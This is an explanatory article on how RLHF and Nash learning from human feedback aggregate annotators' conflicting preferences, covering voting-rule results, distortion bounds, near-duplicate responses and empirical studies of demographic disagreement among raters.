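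The 40% also depend on the larger group's honesty. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. In this example, if just over a third of the larger group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would win. Under the unbeaten policy, the larger group already gets A, so it has no need to lie.

### Who chooses the candidates?

The candidates usually come from language models, so their mix depends on how those models write as well as what developers choose to sample. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and a third response is neither group's favourite. Raising the third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited comparisons.

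They found something similar in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated the preferences of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else over the four possible answers, then computed Borda scores. When the answers were sampled equally, the one next to "not at all likely" scored highest, although it was only each group's second or third preference. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed which one scored highest. The calculation used survey answers from a real population but involved no trained language model.

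Near-duplicates cause the same problem. Suppose candidates are again sampled equally, and annotators choose at random between exact copies. With four copies of A, one B and one C, A wins because C is only a sixth of the candidates. More surprisingly, A also wins with four copies of B, one A and one C, so copying the minority's favourite makes it lose. This happens because A beats each extra copy of B with 60% of the vote, while B only ties with its own copies.

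Adding exact copies of a response does not affect an unbeaten policy, except in how it divides that response's probability among them. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the policy, however close they are to the original. For example, if 51% of people prefer a slight rewording of A to the original, the policy switches entirely to the rewording, though this makes little difference to the 40%.

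In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward learning is not robust to near-duplicates. When a response almost identical to an existing one is added, the change in scores is not guaranteed to be small. They illustrated the problem with the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Reward models trained on the original data gave descriptions of romance the highest average score, but adding near-duplicates moved art to the top. Procaccia and colleagues built the example to demonstrate the problem and say that it does not show how common such duplicates are in practice.

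Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates then share a weight, and in the Paris test the average scores barely moved. This removes the effect of how many copies happen to be in the data, but someone must still decide how to measure distance between responses and which responses the space includes. In the 60-40 example, B would win only if C's region filled more than a fifth of that space, so the smaller group's outcome would depend on a technical choice that few of its members would hear about.

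### Strong preferences and hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made the comparison. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may miss out on money they need to attend. If the only options are to mention the grant or omit it, NLHF gives the same result.

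Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example. Everyone values one response at 0.5. Nine in ten people value a second response at 1, but the remaining tenth find it offensive and value it at −10. The second response's average value is −0.1, yet both methods choose it. Even when annotators' choices are noisy, about 56% of comparisons favour the second response.

A person who chooses consistently contributes to a response's Borda score only the share of candidates they rank below it. Once they rank a response last, their contribution can't fall any further, however much they dislike it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, so NLHF can't solve this problem in general either. They also warn that giving full weight to a small group's extreme preferences could be dangerous.

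Distributional preference learning estimates a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The paper that introduced the method tested it on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show the reward model which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the unsafe response on 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness alone. The new method detected the conflict. In one version, the responses explained 53% of the variation in estimated scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its spread cut the rate of unsafe preferences from 32% to 13%.

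The same caution might help a minority. In the 60-40 example, the lowest utility anyone gets is 0 from A and 0.6 from B. But the experiment separated two labelling instructions, not two groups of people, and a response that 1% of users hate will be much harder to spot than one that half the instructions forbid.

### When developers keep only the majority's vote

The Borda result assumes that the training data preserve the split between annotators. Many developers instead replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Reward learning then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the 60-40 example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first however often C appears, and the 40% lose their advantage. Swamy and colleagues describe reward-based RLHF in general as akin to computing Copeland winners,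 but that description fits only data reduced to majority choices.

Often each comparison has only one label. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities, and chooses a Condorcet winner, if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the majority for each pair is then just the one person who labeled it. Suppose a different randomly drawn person labels each of the three pairs in the 60-40 example. B comes first with probability 0.40 and A with probability 0.36. Otherwise, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. A real reward model also pools evidence from similar responses, which probably brings it closer to the Borda result, but three labels are not enough to determine what the majority of the larger population prefers.

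### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it can't set each response's score independently. It computes scores from features of the text, and changing the weight of one feature changes the scores of many responses. When scores can be set independently, reward learning always ranks B above C if everyone prefers B to C. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, even if each person's preferences also follow such a sum.

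Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one person. Here is a version with numbers. Three responses have two features each: x is (1, 0), y is (0, 0) and z is (−0.1, 0.1). The person gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so her values are 0.5 for x, 0 for y and 0.05 for z. A Bradley-Terry model is then fitted to her three pairwise choices, with a limit on the total size of the weights. Nearly all the available weight goes to the first feature because x differs so much from y and z in that feature. As a result, the fitted model scores z below y, even though she prefers z to y.

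In real training, disagreement between people can keep the reward weights small. A large score gap along a disputed direction raises the training loss, because some people's choices contradict it. With small weights, disputed preferences about major features can outweigh a unanimous preference that depends on a minor one.

More flexible models do not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the failure to polynomials of any fixed degree and to simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on their parameters. They show that weighted sums satisfy unanimity, under further assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences are of equal length. Real comparison data are unlikely to meet these conditions, and even when they do, the model can contradict consistent majority preferences.

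Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often this happens with real judgments. They used data from the Habermas Machine project, in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. When they fitted weighted sums of 768 text features to 500 groups at a time, Bradley-Terry learning reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A method designed to reduce such reversals lowered these rates to 0.4% and 1.7% with the same features, so most of the reversals came from the way Bradley-Terry learning fits the weights. Developers who also train the features may get lower rates.

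When the model reverses a unanimous preference, everyone is worse off, including the minority. Reversing majority preferences doesn't reliably protect the minority either, because whether the model does this depends partly on the features of the two responses, which need not be related to how much the outvoted people stood to lose.

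## Do unbeaten policies serve users well on average?

In the 60-40 example, A gives users an average utility of 0.60 and B gives them 0.76, so an unbeaten policy that always answers A gives users about a fifth less utility on average than always answering B would. Majority comparison can lead to much larger losses. Suppose 51% of people value x at 0.01 and y at 0, while the other 49% value y at 1 and x at 0. The unbeaten policy always gives x, but always giving y would produce 96 times the average utility.

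The strongest theoretical result in favour of NLHF is about average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved that no method has a better worst-case guarantee than NLHF when each user supplies one comparison, however many users there are. The result depends on people making mistakes, and making more of them when less is at stake.

### Distortion and noisy choices

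The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get half the average utility they could have had. This assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person compares responses by their own Bradley-Terry model. A person with utilities u prefers y to z with probability

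σ(β(u(y) − u(z))),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they like better and is the same for everyone. Unlike in reward learning, each person has their own utilities, and they can disagree as much as they like.

Under this assumption, the distortion of NLHF is at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Chance of choosing a response worth 0.1 over one worth 0 | NLHF's distortion |
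|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 55% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% | 2.53 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 5.00 |

Nobody knows the right β for real annotators. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst response over the best in 1% of comparisons between the two, β is about 4.6 and the factor is about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

### Why the bound holds

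The proof bounds the logistic function between two straight lines. Let s = σ(β) − 1/2, the amount by which a person's chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 exceeds one half. For a utility gap d between 0 and 1, the curve σ(βd) − 1/2 rises from zero and flattens as d grows. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, βd/4, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, sd.

Take one person, who values the trained policy's response at u and some rival's response at v. If u is at least v, the tangent gives σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)(u − v). If u is smaller, the other line gives σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ s(u − v). Since s is never more than β/4, both cases imply

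σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u − sv.

The right-hand side is linear in the two utilities, so averaging it over people and responses turns u and v into average utilities. If the rival is the policy with the highest average utility, an unbeaten policy still wins at least half of all comparisons against it, so the averaged left-hand side is at least zero. The highest average utility is therefore at most the trained policy's multiplied by the factor above, β/(4s).

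This argument does not depend on the number of possible responses, which is unusual. When people never make mistakes, the distortion of even the best randomised voting rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, which would be a useless guarantee for a language model.

The guarantee also holds with the KL penalty but, like the guarantee on win rates, only against policies that stay at least as close to the reference as the unbeaten policy does. Gölz and colleagues point out that when the benchmark shifts with the policy being judged, a method that simply returned the reference policy would score a perfect 1. If the reference model almost never writes the answer that a minority needs, policies that often give that answer may be excluded from the comparison.

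*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a tighter bound for populations that mostly agree. Let D be the factor above, and let R be the average utility if everyone received their own favourite, minus the best average a single policy can achieve. An unbeaten policy falls short of that best average by at most (D − 1)R. In the 60-40 example R is 0.24, so at β = 5 the shortfall can't exceed 0.37. If the policy answers A, the actual shortfall is 0.16. When everyone has the same favourite, R is zero, so there is no shortfall.

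### Who bears the loss

Gölz and colleagues also prove that the factor can't be improved. Their proof uses a population in which a small group cares a great deal about one response and everyone else cares very little.

In the construction at β = 5, calculated with the exact formulas from Brodkey and colleagues, 19.9% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When the special response is compared with any other, the first group chooses it 99.3% of the time and the second group chooses it by mistake 38% of the time, so overall it is chosen exactly half the time. Each user values all the other responses equally, so every comparison in the data has a 50% chance of going either way.

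The special response gives an average utility of 0.20, and any other gives 0.08. The ratio between them is 2.48, and it approaches 2.53 as the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero. But the data would look identical whichever response was the special one, so a method given only one comparison per user can only find it by guessing, and a guess is unlikely to be right when there are many possible responses.

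All of the loss falls on the 20% of users with intense preferences, who get 0 instead of 1. The other users get 0.1 each, the most any response could give them. A policy that never gives the special response is unbeaten here, and its average utility is just within the guarantee.

A small change in the group's size moves the policy from one extreme to the other. If the intense users are 21% of the population, the special response is the Condorcet winner and the policy always gives it, even though nearly four in five users would prefer something else. At 19%, the special response loses to every other response and the policy never gives it, although it would still make average utility 2.3 times as high. The special response has the highest average utility once the group is larger than about 9% of the population. A group between 9% and 20% therefore never gets it under the unbeaten policy, even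 though giving it would maximize average utility.

### Why comparisons can't identify average utility

In this construction, the intense users' stake is ten times as large as everyone else's, but it moves their choices only four times as far from fifty-fifty (49 percentage points, against 12). The logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so each extra unit of utility adds less to the vote.

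If the curve were straight, a response's margin of victory would be proportional to its lead in average utility, and majority comparisons would rank responses correctly. Halpern and colleagues note that with any curve that isn't straight, two populations can produce the same win rates but have different average utilities, even when there are only two responses. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the win rates are already exact. When β is small, people use only the nearly straight middle of the curve, so the factor is only 1.08 at β = 1.

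Collecting several comparisons from each person could help. In the construction, someone who chooses the special response over one alternative is more likely to choose it over the next, and a method might be able to detect this pattern. But neither NLHF nor Bradley-Terry reward learning uses this information. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to every method that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when it loses all its majority contests, however many comparisons each person makes. Most voting rules that theorists consider sensible meet that condition, so protecting an intense minority of this kind would mean sometimes choosing a response that loses every majority contest.

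Shirali and colleagues found that even minimal information about who made each comparison improves the resulting policy, and that full feedback from each type of user makes it possible to learn the policy with the highest average utility. However, they also proved that no loss function of the kind used in DPO can learn that policy without an excessive amount of data.

### Reward learning's weaker guarantee

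Gölz and colleagues show that, without a KL constraint, the distortion of reward learning is at most the square of NLHF's factor, or 6.4 at β = 5. The factor is squared because they have to use the straight-line bounds twice in the proof. They also show that reward learning's guarantee is strictly worse than NLHF's whenever there are at least three responses. For large β, reward learning's distortion is at least about β, twice that of NLHF.

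These are worst-case results, and the order can reverse in a particular example. In the 60-40 example with equal sampling, reward learning chooses B, the response with the highest average utility.

Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy makes the worst case for reward learning much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a population with three responses, a, b and c. A tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. Annotators see c about e^β times as often as a or b, but the reference policy splits its answers between a and b and almost never gives c. The limit lets training move probability freely between a and b, but not raise the probability of c by enough to matter.

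Almost every comparison of a or b is then against c, and both usually lose. The minority's votes for b can still outnumber the extra mistakes others make in favour of a. At β = 5, a minority of 3% is enough to give b a higher fitted score than a, and RLHF then answers b nearly every time, provided the reference policy gives c rarely enough. The average utility is 0.03, whereas always answering a would give 0.19. The gap grows exponentially as β increases.

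In this case the 97% are worse off and the 3% get their favourite. NLHF avoids the error by comparing a with b directly, and a wins 71% of those comparisons. NLHF achieves its better average by overruling the preference of the 3%.

RLHF has no bound for a given β if developers choose the two responses in each pair together instead of drawing them independently. Gölz and colleagues see the same risk in leaderboards that rank chatbots with a single Bradley-Terry model, because the best-known leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

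Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), who include Haghtalab from the earlier paper, replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF. Their version of RLHF clips extreme values of the fitted rewards before training the policy. They trace the loss to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference policy produces. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularisation, the distortion grows like β times B, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, as for NLHF.

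According to Brodkey and colleagues, the matching result applies when developers draw both responses independently from the reference policy, β is at least 1 and the comparisons are unlimited. The result gives only the order of growth, so a distortion of 3β would satisfy it. At β = 5, that would be 15, compared with 2.53 for NLHF. Gölz and colleagues had left the matching case open, so the new result answers the most damaging part of their criticism. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's outputs come close to the sampling condition, while those who reuse comparisons of other models' responses may be far from it. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss from a mismatch is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

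### The 60-40 example with noise

So far, everyone in the 60-40 example has always chosen the response they like better. If they choose by the Bradley-Terry rule instead, the smaller group can win under NLHF.

The larger group prefers A to B by 0.4, and the smaller group prefers B to A by 1. The share of comparisons that A wins against B is therefore

0.6 · σ(0.4β) + 0.4 · σ(−β).

Both A and B beat C at every β, so whichever of them wins this contest is the Condorcet winner.

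| β | Share of comparisons A wins against B | Unbeaten policy always gives | Average utility | Smaller group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | B | 0.76 | 1 |
| 3 | 48% | B | 0.76 | 1 |
| 4 | 51% | A | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 53% | A | 0.60 | 0 |
| No mistakes | 60% | A | 0.60 | 0 |

The switch comes at a β of about 3.8, where members of the larger group choose B by mistake about 18% of the time because they only slightly prefer A. Members of the smaller group choose A by mistake only about 2% of the time, so the error rates are a crude measure of how much people care.

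The smaller group's stake is 2.5 times as large as the larger group's. When β is close to zero, its average lean in the vote is also 2.5 times as large, which more than makes up for the larger group having 1.5 times as many members. As β rises, both groups become nearly certain and the ratio of their leans falls towards 1. The larger group starts to win when the ratio drops below 1.5. But with these utilities, a group smaller than about 29% loses at every β, and A then has the higher average utility too.

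More reliable choices therefore make the minority worse off in this example. Better data collection can have the same effect. Suppose β is 3, so that B wins with 52% of the vote. A developer then asks each annotator the same question three times and keeps the answer given at least twice. If the mistakes are independent, A now wins with 52%, and the smaller group goes from always getting its favourite to always getting its last choice. A also wins when β is 4.6, the value Gölz and colleagues use as an illustration.

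The protection depends on the kind of mistakes people make. If everyone chose wrongly 20% of the time regardless of the stakes, A would win with 56%, and no error rate below one half would change the winner. It also matters that both groups have the same β. If the larger group's β is 3 but the smaller group's is 1, perhaps because its members are judging text in a second language, A wins with 57%. The smaller group would then look indifferent in the comparisons when it was only less accurate.

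Reward learning discounts strong preferences in a similar way. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses the case where utilities are weighted sums of response features and the differences between responses follow a Gaussian distribution. The fitted reward is then proportional to an average of people's utilities, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. That variance is 0.25 for a person choosing at random and 0.007 for a person who is 99.3% sure. Because the weights multiply the utilities, a strong preference still has more influence than a weak one, but the influence levels off as the preference grows.

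### What an average leaves open for a subgroup

A method with perfect information and a distortion of exactly 1 could still give a minority nothing. If 60% of users value x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 40% value x at 0 and y at 1, the policy with the highest average utility always gives x. This leaves the 40% with a utility of 0 without violating a guarantee about average utility.

A distortion above 1 leaves more room for a group to lose utility. Removing all of a group's utility on a prompt lowers the average by at most the group's share of the population. If the best policy achieves an average of 0.8 on that prompt, the bound at β = 5 allows the average to fall to 0.32, so it would not rule out removing all utility from a group of 48%. Even at β = 1, it would not rule out doing this to a group of 6%. NLHF usually won't do anything this extreme, but the average-utility theorem doesn't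 prevent it.

Brodkey and colleagues found a milder version of this in ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training and used other people's ratings to measure the results. Compared with serving the four coffees equally often, NLHF raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. The study shows that such losses can occur with ordinary tastes, without a population designed to produce them. But it is exploratory, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data, so we can't tell from it how common the losses are.

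Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for a population with diverse preferences, and leave open how to extend their analysis to fairness. Brodkey and colleagues have since extended the analysis to separate groups by letting the policy depend on who is asking.

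## How deeply do annotator groups disagree?

How badly an unbeaten policy can serve a group depends on how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. A group loses just over half of its comparisons if 48% of its members prefer the policy's response, but nearly all of them if only 5% do. The guarantee holds in both cases, so only data on real people can show which is more typical.

### Who gets to choose the model?

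*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) pairs chatbot ratings with detailed profiles of the raters. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, read up to four responses from different models and rated each response from 1 to 100. The researchers asked for two conversations on any subject, two about the participant's own values and two about something controversial, so the prompts are probably more divisive than ordinary ones.

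The researchers then used the ratings to simulate a developer who lets a small panel choose one model for everyone. Each panel picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well that model served the whole population and particular groups within it. Some panels contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from a representative sample. Others contained 100 people who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old.

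Small panels were more likely to choose a model that served people worse on average. In the US sample, panels of men also tended to choose worse for the population than representative panels did. Panels of white people appeared to choose better for the population than representative panels of the same size, possibly because white people are the majority and 100 of them give a clearer reading of what the majority likes. But non-white participants were worse off with those choices, which a comparison of averages alone would miss.

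Participants in the US sample usually compared four responses, and even the most popular model was their favourite only 45% of the time. That model could still have beaten each of the others head to head, so this figure doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner.

### How often does a group disagree with the population?

The most useful measure of disagreement would be the share of prompts on which a group's majority prefers a different response from the population's majority, but no published study seems to report it. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of whole models.

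*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which the research recruitment company Prolific compared 28 models. Each of its 23,404 participants in the US and UK chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. US participants aged 18 to 34 ranked Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, first. Participants aged 55 and over ranked it fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

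Khalaf and colleagues sorted the LMArena votes by the language of the prompt. For each pair of chatbots, they calculated how often two randomly drawn language groups would have opposite majorities. For the five most divided pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because voters writing in English disagreed with those writing in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. When two groups have opposite majorities, one of them must disagree with the population, so a randomly drawn group disagrees with the population at least 21% of the time on these pairs. The rate must be lower for a typical pair, which is less divided.

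Reversals of this kind depend on how far apart the groups are and how close the overall vote is. If a group makes up a share p of the population and its support for a response is d percentage points lower than everyone else's, its support is (1 − p)·d points lower than the population's. For a group of 20% and a gap of 10 points, the difference is 8 points, so most of the group can oppose the response only if less than 58% of the population supports it. With a gap of 40 points, most of the group can oppose a response that just under 82% of the population supports.

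A count of reversals would treat these two cases alike, although the first does the group very little harm. If 56% of the population prefer x and the gap is 10 points, 48% of the group still prefer x. A study that reported only how often groups disagree with the population, and not by how much, could greatly overstate the harm.

### How averages hide opposite preferences

Comparisons of whole models can also understate disagreement. Suppose users compare two models, X and Y, on two topics, with the same number of prompts on each. One group makes up 80% of users and the other 20%.

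| | Larger group preferring X | Smaller group preferring X | All users preferring X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Topic 2 | 30% | 90% | 42% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A leaderboard would show X winning 60% of comparisons in both groups, which would hide their disagreement. But a policy can treat each topic differently. If the two models' responses are the only candidates, the unbeaten policy gives X's response on topic 1 and Y's on topic 2. Against a policy that makes the opposite choices, this policy wins 80% of comparisons in the larger group and 20% in the smaller one.

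Averages can also differ between groups that agree about every response. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more often about aliens, a subject on which one model is weak. Men would then rate that model lower on average, even if women would judge each answer the same way. HUMAINE participants chose their own topics, so some of the difference between age groups may come from what they asked about.

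OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports another average that is hard to interpret. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of several prompts whose ideal answer might be subjective. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The figure would be the same whether everyone disagreed with the model on one prompt in five or one person in five disagreed with it on every prompt. OpenAI does not break the figure down by group, but says it hopes to study disagreement among participants in future.

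### Which divisions matter most?

In HUMAINE, model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Rank differences are a crude measure, though, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and a slight difference in preference could move one of them several places. Petrova and colleagues compared only these three divisions and didn't test gender, education or social class.

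In PRISM, region seemed to matter as well. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Meta's Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But these are selected examples, and Kirk and colleagues found that the rankings vary a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional shifts could be chance.

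A larger survey suggests that country is a poor guide to what someone wants. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, so about 5,000 people answered each one. For each prompt, they chose between a language model's default answer, two responses that reflected opposite values, and a balanced response. Most prompts contrasted either secular with traditional values, or self-expression with economic and physical security.

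In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but substantial numbers leaned clearly in each direction on both contrasts. Within the US, for example, some users would want a religious response to a bereavement and others a secular one. The researchers also tested 21 language models and found that their responses in English matched the values of only 41% of people. The survey shows that people divide when they choose between responses prepared to differ in values, but it can't show how often the candidate responses in ordinary training data would divide them.

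Ali, Zhao and colleagues (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*) had different groups judge the same responses, which avoids the problem of participants choosing their own topics. Their 1,095 participants in the US and Germany rated responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities.

| Division | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | Men rated responses 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did |
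| Politics | Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware and 28% more sensitive than liberals did |
| Ethnicity | Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than white participants did |
| Age | People aged 51 to 60 rated them 41% less helpful than younger people did |

The percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings and are probably differences in odds, so an 18% difference may mean that the share of people who call a response toxic shifts by only a few percentage points. Ratings differed by age only for helpfulness, and by gender only for toxicity and bias. A group may therefore hold a minority view on one quality and share the majority view on another, even for the same response.

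None of these studies reports how experts' choices differ from other people's. This is a serious gap because a doctor and a patient may want different answers to the same medical question, and few annotators will be doctors.

### How much do demographic labels explain?

In the available data, demographic labels usually explain only a small part of the variation in people's judgments. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports on how people labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest association was between an annotator's political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, squaring this number gives the share of the variation that the grouping accounts for, here about 7%. Ideology accounts for about 3% of the variation in hate speech labels. These figures are only a rough guide, because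 labelling a post is a different task from choosing between responses, and the total variation includes differences between posts as well as between people.

Ali and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well people within each group agreed about toxicity. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. The score was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, but both would be high if gender were the main source of disagreement. For white, Black, liberal and conservative participants, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

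*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise suggests that in some datasets individual preferences may drive more of the variation than group membership. It also finds that the groups that matter differ between datasets. A developer therefore can't choose a list of protected groups once and expect it to capture the main disagreements on every subject.

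The share of variation in choices that group membership explains is a poor measure of how much groups disagree and of what a small group stands to lose. Suppose a group is 10% of the population, 80% of its members prefer y to x, and 60% of everyone else prefer x to y. Overall, 56% of people prefer x. Group membership explains only 6% of the variation in choices, because the group is small and both sides are internally divided. Yet if the policy always gives x, four in five members of the group get the response they like less.

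The rest of the variation is a mixture of stable personal taste and noise. The difference matters for outvoted users because someone who always wants shorter answers can lose on prompt after prompt, while someone who chooses at random between two responses loses nothing by being outvoted. To separate taste from noise, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question more than once, and none of these studies reports doing so. Repeated questions would also help to estimate β, the reliability of people's choices, on which the guarantee about average utility depends.

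There is some evidence that most disagreement isn't simple error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that over 75% of the annotator disagreements they examined involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that people still disagreed when they had asked almost the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked whether God exists.

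### Which prompts divide people?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better than the other.

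The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the reasons for disagreement. A pair can have more than one reason, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
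| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

Length is the most common reason in both datasets, and it could create a large minority that no demographic survey would find. If 45% of users want short answers and 55% want long ones, a policy that always gives long answers can be unbeaten. The 45% would then be dissatisfied across topics, from recipes to medical advice. This depends on how consistent each person's taste is across topics, which the study did not measure.

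In PRISM, features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores. This is compatible with the finding that style matters so much, because the analysis measured only whether features raise or lower scores on average. If half of the participants liked lists and the other half disliked them to the same degree, lists would have no average effect. Kirk and colleagues also instructed the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, which left little room for disagreement about length.

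Political and moral questions divide people differently. In OpenAI's survey, the gaps between participants and the Model Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, but these gaps don't show that the public was divided. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) offers more direct evidence from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions asked in many countries. For 56.8% of the combinations of question and country, no answer had more than 60% support. Some questions have several possible answers, which makes a large majority less likely, but the figure confirms that national averages conceal a good deal of disagreement.

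Forced choices can also make people look more divided than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports on 107 prompts, each with three annotators. On 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three found more than one response acceptable. Only 19.6% had exactly one such response. If two people accept both x and y but each slightly prefers a different one, a comparison records a disagreement, although both would be satisfied with either response. A minority can lose many such comparisons without much harm, so developers might learn more by asking people which responses they could accept as well as which they prefer.

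Some developers remove samples on which annotators strongly disagree before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out these samples, and they had to recover the individual judgments to study the disagreement. A model trained on that release would have to infer how to handle divisive prompts from prompts on which people mostly agreed.

### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

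Annotators affect a policy through the reward or preference model that developers fit to their choices, and that model may not treat all groups alike. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) audited seven publicly available reward models. One test used 493 US opinion poll questions answered by 60 demographic groups. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities, then compared these with the share of each group that gave each answer. Another test applied the same approach to PRISM.

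The choice of reward model affected the match with people's views more than the choice of group did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly by how well they matched them, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the opinion polls. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and did worse for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views. Steering the models towards a particular group with prompts didn't solve the problem.

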